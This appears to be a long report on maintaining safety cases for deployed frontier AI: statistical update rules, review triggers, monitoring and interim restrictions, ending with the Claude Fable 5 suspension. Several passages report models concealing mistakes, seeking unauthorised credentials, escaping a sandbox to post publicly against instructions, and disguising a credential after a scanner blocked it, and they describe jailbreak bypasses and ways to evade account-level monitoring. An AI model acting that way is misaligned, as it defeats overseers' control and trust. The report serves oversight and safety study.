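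The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the protective system acts, to free the runway sooner. The system now fails the original requirement in 4 of 10 operations. Adding these results to the earlier ones gives 30 successes in 42, or 71 per cent. The new data also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than expected. Together, these revisions raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from the approved 1.6 in 100,000 to 2.4, which is still rated "low" risk. When the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved figure, which is unacceptable even though no aircraft has left the runway.

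Practical drift is the gradual loss of a safety margin through trade-offs that each seem harmless. A deployer could drift by loosening a filter after complaints about refusals, then letting agents run for longer, then giving them another tool. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence of how much margin was left.

In the same example, one breach may prove little. If the protective system still worked 75 per cent of the time, a set of 10 operations would have more than 2 failures about 47 per cent of the time. The operators would reopen the claim after almost every other set, although nothing had changed.

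### Carrying a safety case from one version to the next

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a reusable outline, the continuous-evolution pattern, for systems that keep changing through retraining, new data, new scaffolds and new tools. Its top claim is that a particular system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim in four ways:

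- It made the update under a formal change-control procedure.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one, or from another system, on safety benchmarks.
- The safety performance indicators stay within limits that the developer set in advance.
- An audit trail shows that someone re-examined and approved the revised safety case.

Each claim applies to a stated version of the system under stated controls. The evidence includes regression tests, which are earlier tests the developer reruns to check that an update has not made anything worse. Every piece of evidence has a time stamp and an automatic link to earlier versions. UL 4600 has comparable rules. Ratiu and colleagues report that manufacturers must link indicator data to the configuration it came from and consider, with each software update, whether the indicators need updating too.

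Such records would have shown the invented company at once which claims relied on the old scaffold.

The comparison between versions can easily miss a large decline if the test is small. Suppose the old version lets through 2 of 100 test jailbreaks and the new one lets through 6 of 100. The rate has tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the update would pass. The paper's pattern for marginal risk sets a better standard, because the developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any increase in risk is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand. An update then fails if the test is too small to show this.

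Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual rise in risk, as it can in marginal-risk arguments. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the first one it approved.

The pattern works best for changes that the deployer makes itself. When an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the change bypasses the deployer's change control, so no regression test runs. Regression tests also have the same weaknesses as the original tests. If the testers' scaffold is too weak to bring out a dangerous ability, neither version of the model will show it, and the comparison will show no difference.

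### Confidence as a number

A threshold gives a yes or a no, while evidence for a claim can grow stronger or weaker by degrees. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, therefore attach numbers to each claim. Subjective logic is a method of reasoning that keeps evidence against a claim separate from a mere lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim has four parts:

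- Belief (b) is the weight of evidence that the claim is true.
- Disbelief (d) is the weight of evidence that it is false.
- Uncertainty (u) is the weight left over because there is not enough evidence either way.
- The base rate (a) is the probability that the claim is true in the absence of any evidence, often set at 0.5.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. If r results support the claim and s results count against it, the standard mapping from evidence to opinion is

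b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 represents the initial lack of knowledge, which matters less as results accumulate. The expected value E shares out the uncertainty according to the base rate:

E = b + a × u

With a base rate of 0.5, this becomes

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a deployer claims that its safeguards block jailbreaks, and they block all 98 that its testers try. The deployer then adds a scaffold that splits each task into many small requests, which may be harder for a filter to recognise as harmful. The old tests are now weaker evidence about the product, so the deployer counts each as a tenth of a test. It then runs ten tests with the scaffold, and the safeguards fail in two.

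| Stage | r | s | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 passes with the old scaffold | 98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Old results discounted to a tenth | 9.8 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Ten new tests added, two of them failures | 17.8 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The expected value first falls from 0.99 to 0.92 because uncertainty has gone up, even though no safeguard has failed. It then falls to 0.86 because the safeguards have failed twice, which increases disbelief. A deployer should respond to the first drop with more testing, but the second suggests that the safeguards need repair.

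The deployer has to judge how much to discount the old tests. Counting them in full would have given a final figure of 0.97, counting them at half weight gives 0.95, and ignoring them would have given 0.75. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty as evidence gets older, but leave the rules for doing so to future work. A deployer can at least choose its discount before it sees the new results, and publish the figures that other discounts would have given.

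The expected value is also easy to misread. In this example it estimates the chance that the safeguards will block the next similar jailbreak, not the chance that the safety case is right. Even at the original 0.99, the safeguards would let through far more attempts than the hypothetical company could accept. For an inability claim, the expected value is misleading, because one real success refutes the claim and a value of 0.86 would obscure that.

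#### A heavier penalty for failures

The example uses the standard mapping and adds new results to old ones. Herd and Heinemann's update rule reacts more strongly to failures. They regard a period without violations as weak evidence of safety, but think a violation calls for a prompt response. Their rule combines the new results with the old opinion, then shifts some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief that the new results would justify on their own.

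In the example, the ten new tests alone would give a disbelief of 2/12, or one sixth. If the deployer moved a sixth of its belief to disbelief, the expected value would drop from 0.86 to about 0.73. That is lower than the 0.75 the new tests alone would give, because the two failures are counted twice. The result is useful as an alarm but no longer estimates how often the safeguards work. Herd and Heinemann accept this departure from ordinary probability to get a faster response.

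### Trials so far

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from vehicles, simulations and invented numbers. Ratiu and colleagues describe their argument as initial work. Denney and Pai have a prototype tool that imports data from simulations or sensors and shows which indicators are outside their limits, but their calculations are illustrative. In December 2025, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues wrote in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", and they used collaborative robots as a real-world example.

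Herd and Heinemann tested their rule in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of about 0.96. During the simulated drive, a monitor counted a violation whenever the software missed at least half the cones within a set distance in a single video frame. The monitor updated the opinion every ten frames. Belief dropped when violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards, as the researchers intended. A short drive at night produced too little data to remove much of the uncertainty.

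This shows that the calculation works as designed under favourable conditions. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the monitor could detect every mistake the software made. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the others. Misuse of a frontier model would probably violate that assumption, because one person who finds a working jailbreak may use it hundreds of times.

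*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes a system for linking a safety case's claims to live metrics and partly automating revisions. Cârlan and colleagues proposed the system in 2024, in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, and demonstrated it on a template for a cyber safety case. The 2026 paper tested its own example, the evaluation of tenders (bids for contracts), with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the AI reviewer. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8 per cent between a human and the model, compared with 3.0 per cent between two humans.

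That gap is equivalent to less than one tender in 200, so it supports only "about the same". The study also used the marginal-risk pattern and reported no update to the model, so it did not test the continuous-evolution pattern. Scoring tenders is also very different from the situations involving severe harm that frontier safety cases cover. The paper acknowledges that dynamic safety cases would be hard to run at the scale of a frontier model. Live data could overwhelm the people and software checking it, automatic changes to an argument require a lot of computation, and there are no common standards for managing either.

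### Missing hazards and claims without indicators

An indicator can warn only of a problem that someone thought to measure. If nobody has imagined a certain kind of attack, the safety case contains no claim about it and the deployer collects no data on it. Ratiu and colleagues try to detect such gaps with "meta-SPIs", which are indicators about the indicators. One gives an alarm when a loss occurs even though every indicator lower in the argument looked fine. This lets a car manufacturer learn from minor crashes, but with catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, the first alarm might come too late to help.

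Habli is more optimistic about surprises. He notes that, according to almost all safety theories, accidents are rarely total surprises. The information existed beforehand, but it was hard to find, complicated to analyse, or given low priority. If so, better monitoring should help. This argument is more convincing for industries with a long record of accidents than for frontier AI, because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, it is still unclear which hazardous events AI developers should look for.

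Even when a deployer has identified the hazard, it may have no good indicator to measure. The invented company claimed that its testers had tried as hard as attackers would. The clearest sign that this is wrong is an outsider getting better results, which happens only after the claim has failed. Claims about downloaded copies of a model are even harder to monitor. The simulator could check every cone, but a deployer can't establish every user's intent from a record of requests, because a security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same exploit.

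The methods still have two practical advantages over a written case that nobody maintains. Links between claims, tests and versions show the deployer what to re-examine after a change. Discounting stops 98 old successes from outweighing ten new tests of a different product. Both advantages depend on the quality of the original argument, and a deployer that attaches live data to a poor argument may trust that argument too much.

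Feakins and colleagues object that a justification written after development is only part of a safety case, and their objection applies to dynamic methods too. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions include how to alter training to limit knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first and reduce it only if they can't. A safety case begun after the model is finished comes too late for the best opportunity to eliminate hazards, however often the deployer updates it.

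This objection applies more to starting late than to dynamic methods themselves. Habli co-wrote both the objection and the 2015 proposal, which concerned a system's whole life. Loba and colleagues also want engineers to develop the argument together with the system from the earliest stage. A developer can't change how it trained a model already on sale, but it can use what it learns from that model when it trains the next one. If the invented company traced its model's skill at network attacks to particular training data, it could leave that data out next time, and the new model might need fewer safeguards.

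## Which signals should trigger a review?

A deployer cannot re-examine its whole safety argument every day, so it has to decide beforehand which events, dates or measurements will oblige it to do so. These are its review triggers. Safety performance indicators are one kind of trigger, but they rely on the deployer's own data, which may never include a new scaffold built by an outsider. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

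Company policies have often been too vague to show when a review is due. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed them and the company must act.

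### Where triggers come from

| Source | Claim it mainly tests | When it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | Nothing important has changed since the last review | Up to a full interval late | Sudden changes between reviews |
| Planned changes | The model has only certain tools, budgets and users | Before the change | Changes that outsiders make |
| Capability tests | The model cannot do the harmful thing | Before any harm, if the tests are good | Abilities the testers fail to elicit |
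| Usage monitoring | Attempts at misuse are few, and safeguards stop them | During the misuse or soon after | Use the deployer cannot see, and abilities nobody has tried |
| Incidents and near misses | Safeguards hold, and the model behaves as intended | After something has gone wrong | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| Outside research | The testers tried as hard as attackers would | Unpredictably, perhaps after attackers already know | Discoveries that people keep secret |
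| Better evaluation methods | A model that fails the tests lacks the ability | When the deployer reruns its tests | Older models, if testers use the method only on new ones |

A scheduled review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for evaluation before, during and after deployment or training as a common feature of company policies. But if changes happen at random times, a review every six months finds them three months late on average.

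Planned changes give the earliest warning, because the deployer can test the effects of a new tool, a larger token budget or a new group of customers before launch. A company's own research may also show what a larger budget would do. OpenAI sometimes runs models in much bigger set-ups than it offers to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes its use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A company that has seen its model work at that scale should account for large budgets in its safety argument.

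Capability tests are most useful as triggers when they lead to action before the result is certain. In August 2026 OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of cyber capability defined in the company's safety framework. OpenAI ran more tests, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed the model met the threshold. At that level, a suitably equipped model can find new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human direction.

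Incidents are stronger evidence than test results, but some are too severe to wait for. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers a risk systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A deployer therefore needs to learn from near misses, failures that happen to do little or no harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates any breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also includes investigations of model misbehaviour in its guidelines for safety cases, though these cover training rather than deployment.

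*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which models concealed mistakes or looked for credentials they had no permission to use. In October and again in January, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. A register that groups near misses by kind would show this repetition. OpenAI disclosed the earliest of the six cases about eleven months after it happened. The company now lets any employee flag a suspected case and aims to publish straightforward ones within six business days, or twelve if they need a minor investigation.

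Outside researchers can find what a company's own testers missed, but they often lack access to its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should reveal more than testing the public product would, although four organisations cannot try everything that millions of users will.

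A better evaluation method can undermine a safety argument even if the model and its users stay the same. AISI found that larger token budgets greatly extended models' time horizons on cyber tasks, so any inability claim that relied on small budgets needed to be reviewed. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards may need strengthening when scaffolds improve, even if the model's own capabilities have not changed.

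### How monitoring works in deployment

The fastest form of monitoring is a classifier, a model that scores each exchange with a user and can block it immediately. But the number of alerts is a poor measure of misuse, because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. The deployer has to confirm which alerts are real misuse before comparing their number with what the safety argument assumed.

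Some harmful projects consist of requests that look innocent one at a time, so investigators also read through an account's history. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that, after release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or unauthorised copying of a model's abilities, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. Unlike a classifier reading a single exchange, they can combine evidence from several accounts, but the harm may already have happened by the time they find it.

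EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools. Before a public release, OpenAI also examines alerts from employees' use of the model. These alerts can therefore trigger a review before any customer has access.

An agent's actions need a different kind of review because the agent may do something dangerous even when the user's request is harmless. Reviewers read the record of its commands, tool calls and, where available, written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of checks for the company's internal agents. Probes first look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the record, followed by an investigative agent, a further automated investigation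 and a response by people. This lets a company run simple checks widely and reserve intensive ones for suspicious cases.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the work. Most of the delay came after the alert, so a faster detector would have made little difference.

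Reviewing records works less well if a model stops stating its intentions, such as a plan to cheat, in its reasoning. OpenAI tests for this during training and before release. A worse result should trigger a review of any claim that the deployer would notice misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a METR report by Rein and Kaufman (2026), found several other gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026.

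Threat intelligence is information about particular attackers and their methods. A deployer can gather it from its own investigations, other companies and governments, and use it to check the safety argument's assumptions about who will misuse the model and how. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which others could use to train their own models. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the campaign on 30 September. OpenAI may have acted well before then, but other deployers that rely on public reports would have learned of the method almost three months after that earliest activity.

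### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that appeared only when a model could keep working for a long time. The internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI missed the failures in its tests before deployment and discovered them during limited, monitored use inside the company.

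Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the new one often kept trying. In one exercise, it had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, and OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The exercise's own instructions were to submit the results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work publicly, so a test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no escape.

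OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model disguised a login credential after a scanner blocked its first attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. A safeguard that approves or blocks single actions may therefore miss what the actions lead to together.

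OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

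The report gives no rates, so the improvement is hard to measure. The replays did not always reproduce the misbehaviour, and tests built from past incidents mainly cover failures that have already happened. The case for limited access is stronger, because limiting access exposed the problem while few people were using the model. A deployer that plans to let a model run for days instead of minutes should run new tests, even if the model's tools stay the same.

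OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious, then adjusted them to interrupt users less often. Any deployer that sets a threshold faces a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed problems.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold should follow from the safety argument. Suppose a deployer's argument assumes that four users a month get past its safeguards, and that investigators find and confirm half of these cases. The deployer should then expect two confirmed incidents a month. If incidents are independent and happen at a steady rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k incidents is

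P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ, the expected number of incidents per month, is 2. Four or more incidents occur by chance in about 14 per cent of months, and six or more in about 1.7 per cent. The table compares three thresholds and shows how quickly each would reveal a doubling of the true rate.

| Monthly count that triggers a review | False alarms while the rate is still 2 | Chance of an alarm each month if the rate rises to 4 | Average wait for that alarm |
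|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% of months, or 1.7 a year | 57% | 1.8 months |
| 5 or more | 5.3% of months, or 0.6 a year | 37% | 2.7 months |
| 6 or more | 1.7% of months, or 0.2 a year | 21% | 4.7 months |

With a threshold of six incidents, the deployer has a false alarm about once in five years but takes almost five months on average to notice that the incident rate has doubled. With a threshold of four, it notices in less than two months but has a false alarm about every seven months. It can use both thresholds, doing a quick check at four incidents and a formal review at six.

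Counting incidents over a longer period also makes a sustained increase easier to detect. If the deployer expects six incidents a quarter and reviews its argument at eleven, it has about as few false alarms as with the monthly threshold of six, but a 65 per cent chance of catching a doubling of the incident rate within the quarter, compared with 52 per cent. The quarterly count is slower to reveal a sudden large jump, so it works best alongside a monthly one.

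These calculations apply only to events that are expected to happen occasionally under the safety argument. If an event is supposed to be impossible under that argument, one confirmed case should trigger a review.

The deployer should also decide in advance what it will do if a model crosses a risk threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold, and leaving a safety margin in both. For example, a company could commit to blocking 99.9 per cent of test jailbreaks once a model succeeds in a tenth of its simulated attacks. If the safeguards fall short of their threshold, the company should pause development or deployment until they meet it.

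#### When the count misleads

The number of confirmed incidents can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the safeguards, or stay the same while misuse grows.

| What changes | Users who get past safeguards each month | Share that investigators confirm | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Investigators get better | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| The number of users grows by half | 6 | 50% | 3 |
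| The safeguards weaken, and half as many users again get past them | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Twice as many users get past the safeguards, but they hide better | 8 | 25% | 2 |

A deployer with an expected count of 3 incidents a month will see four or more in 35 per cent of months and six or more in 8 per cent, whatever the cause. To tell the causes apart, the deployer needs to know its detection rate, which it can estimate by regularly running known test cases through its monitoring. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

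The deployer can also divide the number of incidents by the number of users, but this rate is suitable only for checking a claim about the risk from each user. If the safety argument sets a limit on total harm, an increase in users can push harm past that limit even when the safeguards work as well as before.

Large monthly counts are more common when incidents come in groups. Suppose every working jailbreak leads to two incidents, and there is one such pair a month on average. The expected count is still 2, but the chance of four or more incidents in a month rises from 14 to 26 per cent, and the chance of six or more rises from 1.7 to 8 per cent. Counting separate campaigns instead of accounts reduces the problem.

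A very low count also deserves attention. When two incidents are expected each month, a single month with none is normal, but the chance of three such months in a row is only about 1 in 400. The deployer should check that its monitoring still works and that investigators don't have a backlog of cases to confirm.

### What monitoring cannot see

Monitoring is better at detecting attempts and harm than at showing what a model could do. If a new kind of attack needs a scaffold that nobody has built yet, the incident count won't change, and monitoring may not reveal the risk until the attack happens.

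People can also divide their work among several accounts so that none looks suspicious. Suppose a harmful project takes 20 requests, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a flag, and the deployer investigates any account with three flags. If one account makes all the requests, the chance of an investigation is about 32 per cent. If ten accounts make two requests each, no account can reach three flags, so the deployer investigates none of them. Investigators may be able to link the accounts, but they cannot see requests sent to another company's model.

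Services that resell access create a similar gap, because many people may reach the model through one business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that, from 20 November 2026, services that let others use OpenAI's models directly need the company's approval. An app that only builds a model into its own features does not need approval for that reason alone. The rule should help OpenAI learn which services exist, but the company still needs information about their users.

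Some use leaves no record that the deployer can examine later. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promise privacy safeguards when the company monitors use, and customers have good reasons to want them. But a deployer that keeps no log of a customer's requests can only check each one as it arrives, and cannot search the account's history when it learns of a new kind of misuse. An agent on a customer's own computer may also do things that never appear in its requests to the deployer.

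The deployer cannot monitor downloaded or stolen copies of the weights. A competitor may also reproduce some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the deployed model's outputs, and the deployer will not see how people use the competitor's model.

A deployer needs to repeat its elicitation on a schedule even if monitoring has found nothing, and a small monthly test between these rounds can give earlier warning. For example, the deployer could use the best public scaffold to make 20 attempts at a task the model has always failed. If the model's success rate on that task has risen to 10 per cent, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and a single success would be reason enough to bring the full tests forward. The results also apply to exact copies of the weights, although the deployer may be unable to do anything about those copies.

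### Matching the response to the trigger

If every trigger led to a full reassessment, staff would have a reason to set the thresholds too high. A deployer can instead start with a smaller check and escalate if it confirms a problem.

| Trigger | Size of response | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|
| A new public scaffold does better on ordinary tasks | Quick retest | Tries the scaffold on the dangerous tasks the model came closest to completing |
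| Four or five confirmed incidents in a month when it expected two | Quick check | Looks for changes in detection, user numbers or a single campaign |
| A planned new tool, larger budget, longer run or wider access | Targeted retest before launch | Tests the claims that assumed the old conditions |
| A near miss | Targeted review | Finds out why the safeguard failed, builds a test from the case and looks for similar ones |
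| Six or more confirmed incidents in a month when it expected two | Targeted review | Re-estimates the number of attempts and how many get past the safeguards |
| An outsider elicits an ability that the testers missed | Targeted review, then wider retesting if the finding holds | Retests every claim that relied on the same testers or scaffold |
| A better method shows that the old tests were too weak | Wide retest | Reruns the tests behind every affected claim |
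| A scheduled review date | Full re-elicitation | Tests the same weights with current scaffolds and budgets, and checks the argument's other assumptions |
| A model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, or a severe incident occurs | Full reassessment | Re-examines the whole argument and decides whether use can continue meanwhile |

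## What should a deployer do while the argument is being revised?

A full reassessment can take weeks, and people keep using the model while it is under way. The invented company estimated that its safeguards would let through 1.2 successful attacks a year, against a limit of 0.1. At that rate, one month of normal service would use up the year's allowance. The company therefore needs interim measures, which are temporary restrictions that keep the risk acceptable while staff test and repair the argument.

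### Seven measures, from mildest to strictest

Companies have published little about how quickly such measures take effect. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called frontier mitigations "nascent". The speeds below are rough estimates for a deployer that runs the model on its own servers.

| Measure | Speed | Cost to legitimate users | Claim it helps restore |
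|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Hours to days | Less privacy | The deployer will notice misuse and stop it early |
| Lower usage limits | Hours | Long jobs take longer or fail | Nobody can give the model enough attempts or computation to succeed |
| Removing a tool | Hours | People who relied on the tool lose it | The system lacks an affordance that the attack needs |
| Stricter classifiers | Hours to move a threshold, days or weeks to train a new classifier | More blocked requests that were harmless | The safeguards stop nearly all harmful requests |
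| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing already exists | Worse answers to some requests | Risky requests get no more help than the weaker model can give |
| Restricting access to vetted users | Hours with a ready list of users, weeks without one | Everyone else loses access | The people who can reach the dangerous ability are trustworthy |
| Suspension | Hours | Everyone loses the model | Nobody can misuse the copy on the deployer's servers |

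Closer monitoring does not block anything by itself, so it suits a finding that looks minor or doubtful. It works better if the deployer has kept earlier records. For Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model released in June 2026, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks with customers but said it needed the data to study jailbreaks. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a way to reduce those drawbacks, a system Anthropic opened in public beta in November that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

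Lower usage limits work best against attacks that need many tries. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from 500 to 50 lowers the attacker's overall chance from 92 to 22 per cent. But a limit on each account does little against someone with ten accounts. Removing a tool that the attack depends on works however many accounts the attacker has.

A stricter classifier blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. If the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent on a service that handles 10 million harmless requests a day, the classifier blocks another 20,000 of them daily. In cybersecurity, many of the harmless requests blocked come from defenders. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, complains that restrictive models hamper security teams while they are responding to live incidents. He was writing for the blog of Cisco, a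 security company, but the concern is reasonable because a defender can't wait for an appeal during an attack.

The deployer can send blocked requests to a weaker model, so that users get a worse answer instead of none. For those requests, the deployer can then rely on the weaker model's own safety argument. The classifier must still recognise these requests, so this does little against a bypass that makes harmful requests look innocent.

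Vetting users requires a system prepared in advance. Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing and exploit development in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to known good actors. A deployer without a vetting system has to refuse honest specialists even in normal times, and in an emergency it may have to choose between serving everyone and serving nobody. Suspension is quick, but attackers keep any exploits they have already obtained.

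### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is during the review, whether anyone could reverse it, and how confident the deployer is in the finding. A simple calculation combines most of these:

expected cost = C + p × H × (1 − e)

Here C is the burden the measure places on legitimate users, and p is the probability that the finding is real. H is the harm to expect during the review if the finding is real and the deployer does nothing, combining severity and likelihood, and e is the share of H that the measure prevents.

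The next table gives costs in invented units. Monitoring costs 1 unit and prevents 20 per cent of the harm, a stricter classifier costs 5 and prevents 80 per cent, vetting costs 20 and prevents 95 per cent, and suspension costs 60 and prevents all the harm.

| Measure | H = 100, p = 50% | H = 1,000, p = 1% | H = 1,000, p = 50% | H = 1,000, p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 10 | 500 | 900 |
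| Closer monitoring | 41 | 9 | 401 | 721 |
| Stricter classifier | **15** | **7** | 105 | 185 |
| Vetted users only | 22.5 | 20.5 | **45** | 65 |
| Suspension | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

When the possible harm is large enough, even a 1 per cent chance that the finding is real justifies a stricter classifier, so the deployer should not wait for full confirmation to act. Suspension is the best option only when the harm is large and the finding is nearly certain, and even then it is only slightly better than vetting. A deployer without a vetting system would have to compare suspension with the classifier, and suspension would then also be the better option at a 50 per cent chance.

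Estimates of H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so when the choice is close, the deployer should favor the option whose consequences it can reverse, since it can restore access within a day but can't undo a death. If the harm would be permanent and the evidence is unclear, it makes sense to start with a strict measure and relax it as results come in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models.

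H should include only harm that attackers could not cause as easily with other tools. This marginal-risk argument was central to the dispute over Fable 5.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this model can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, and the argument for releasing it depended heavily on its safeguards.

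Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before release. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking them, and Anthropic said that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

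Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

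Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check nationality.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

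#### What the two sides said

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied that standard to every company, new releases would essentially stop, because nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same weaknesses. Every model tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5 and had involved only routine defensive work.

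The government explained its reasons less fully. Bove reports that it acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

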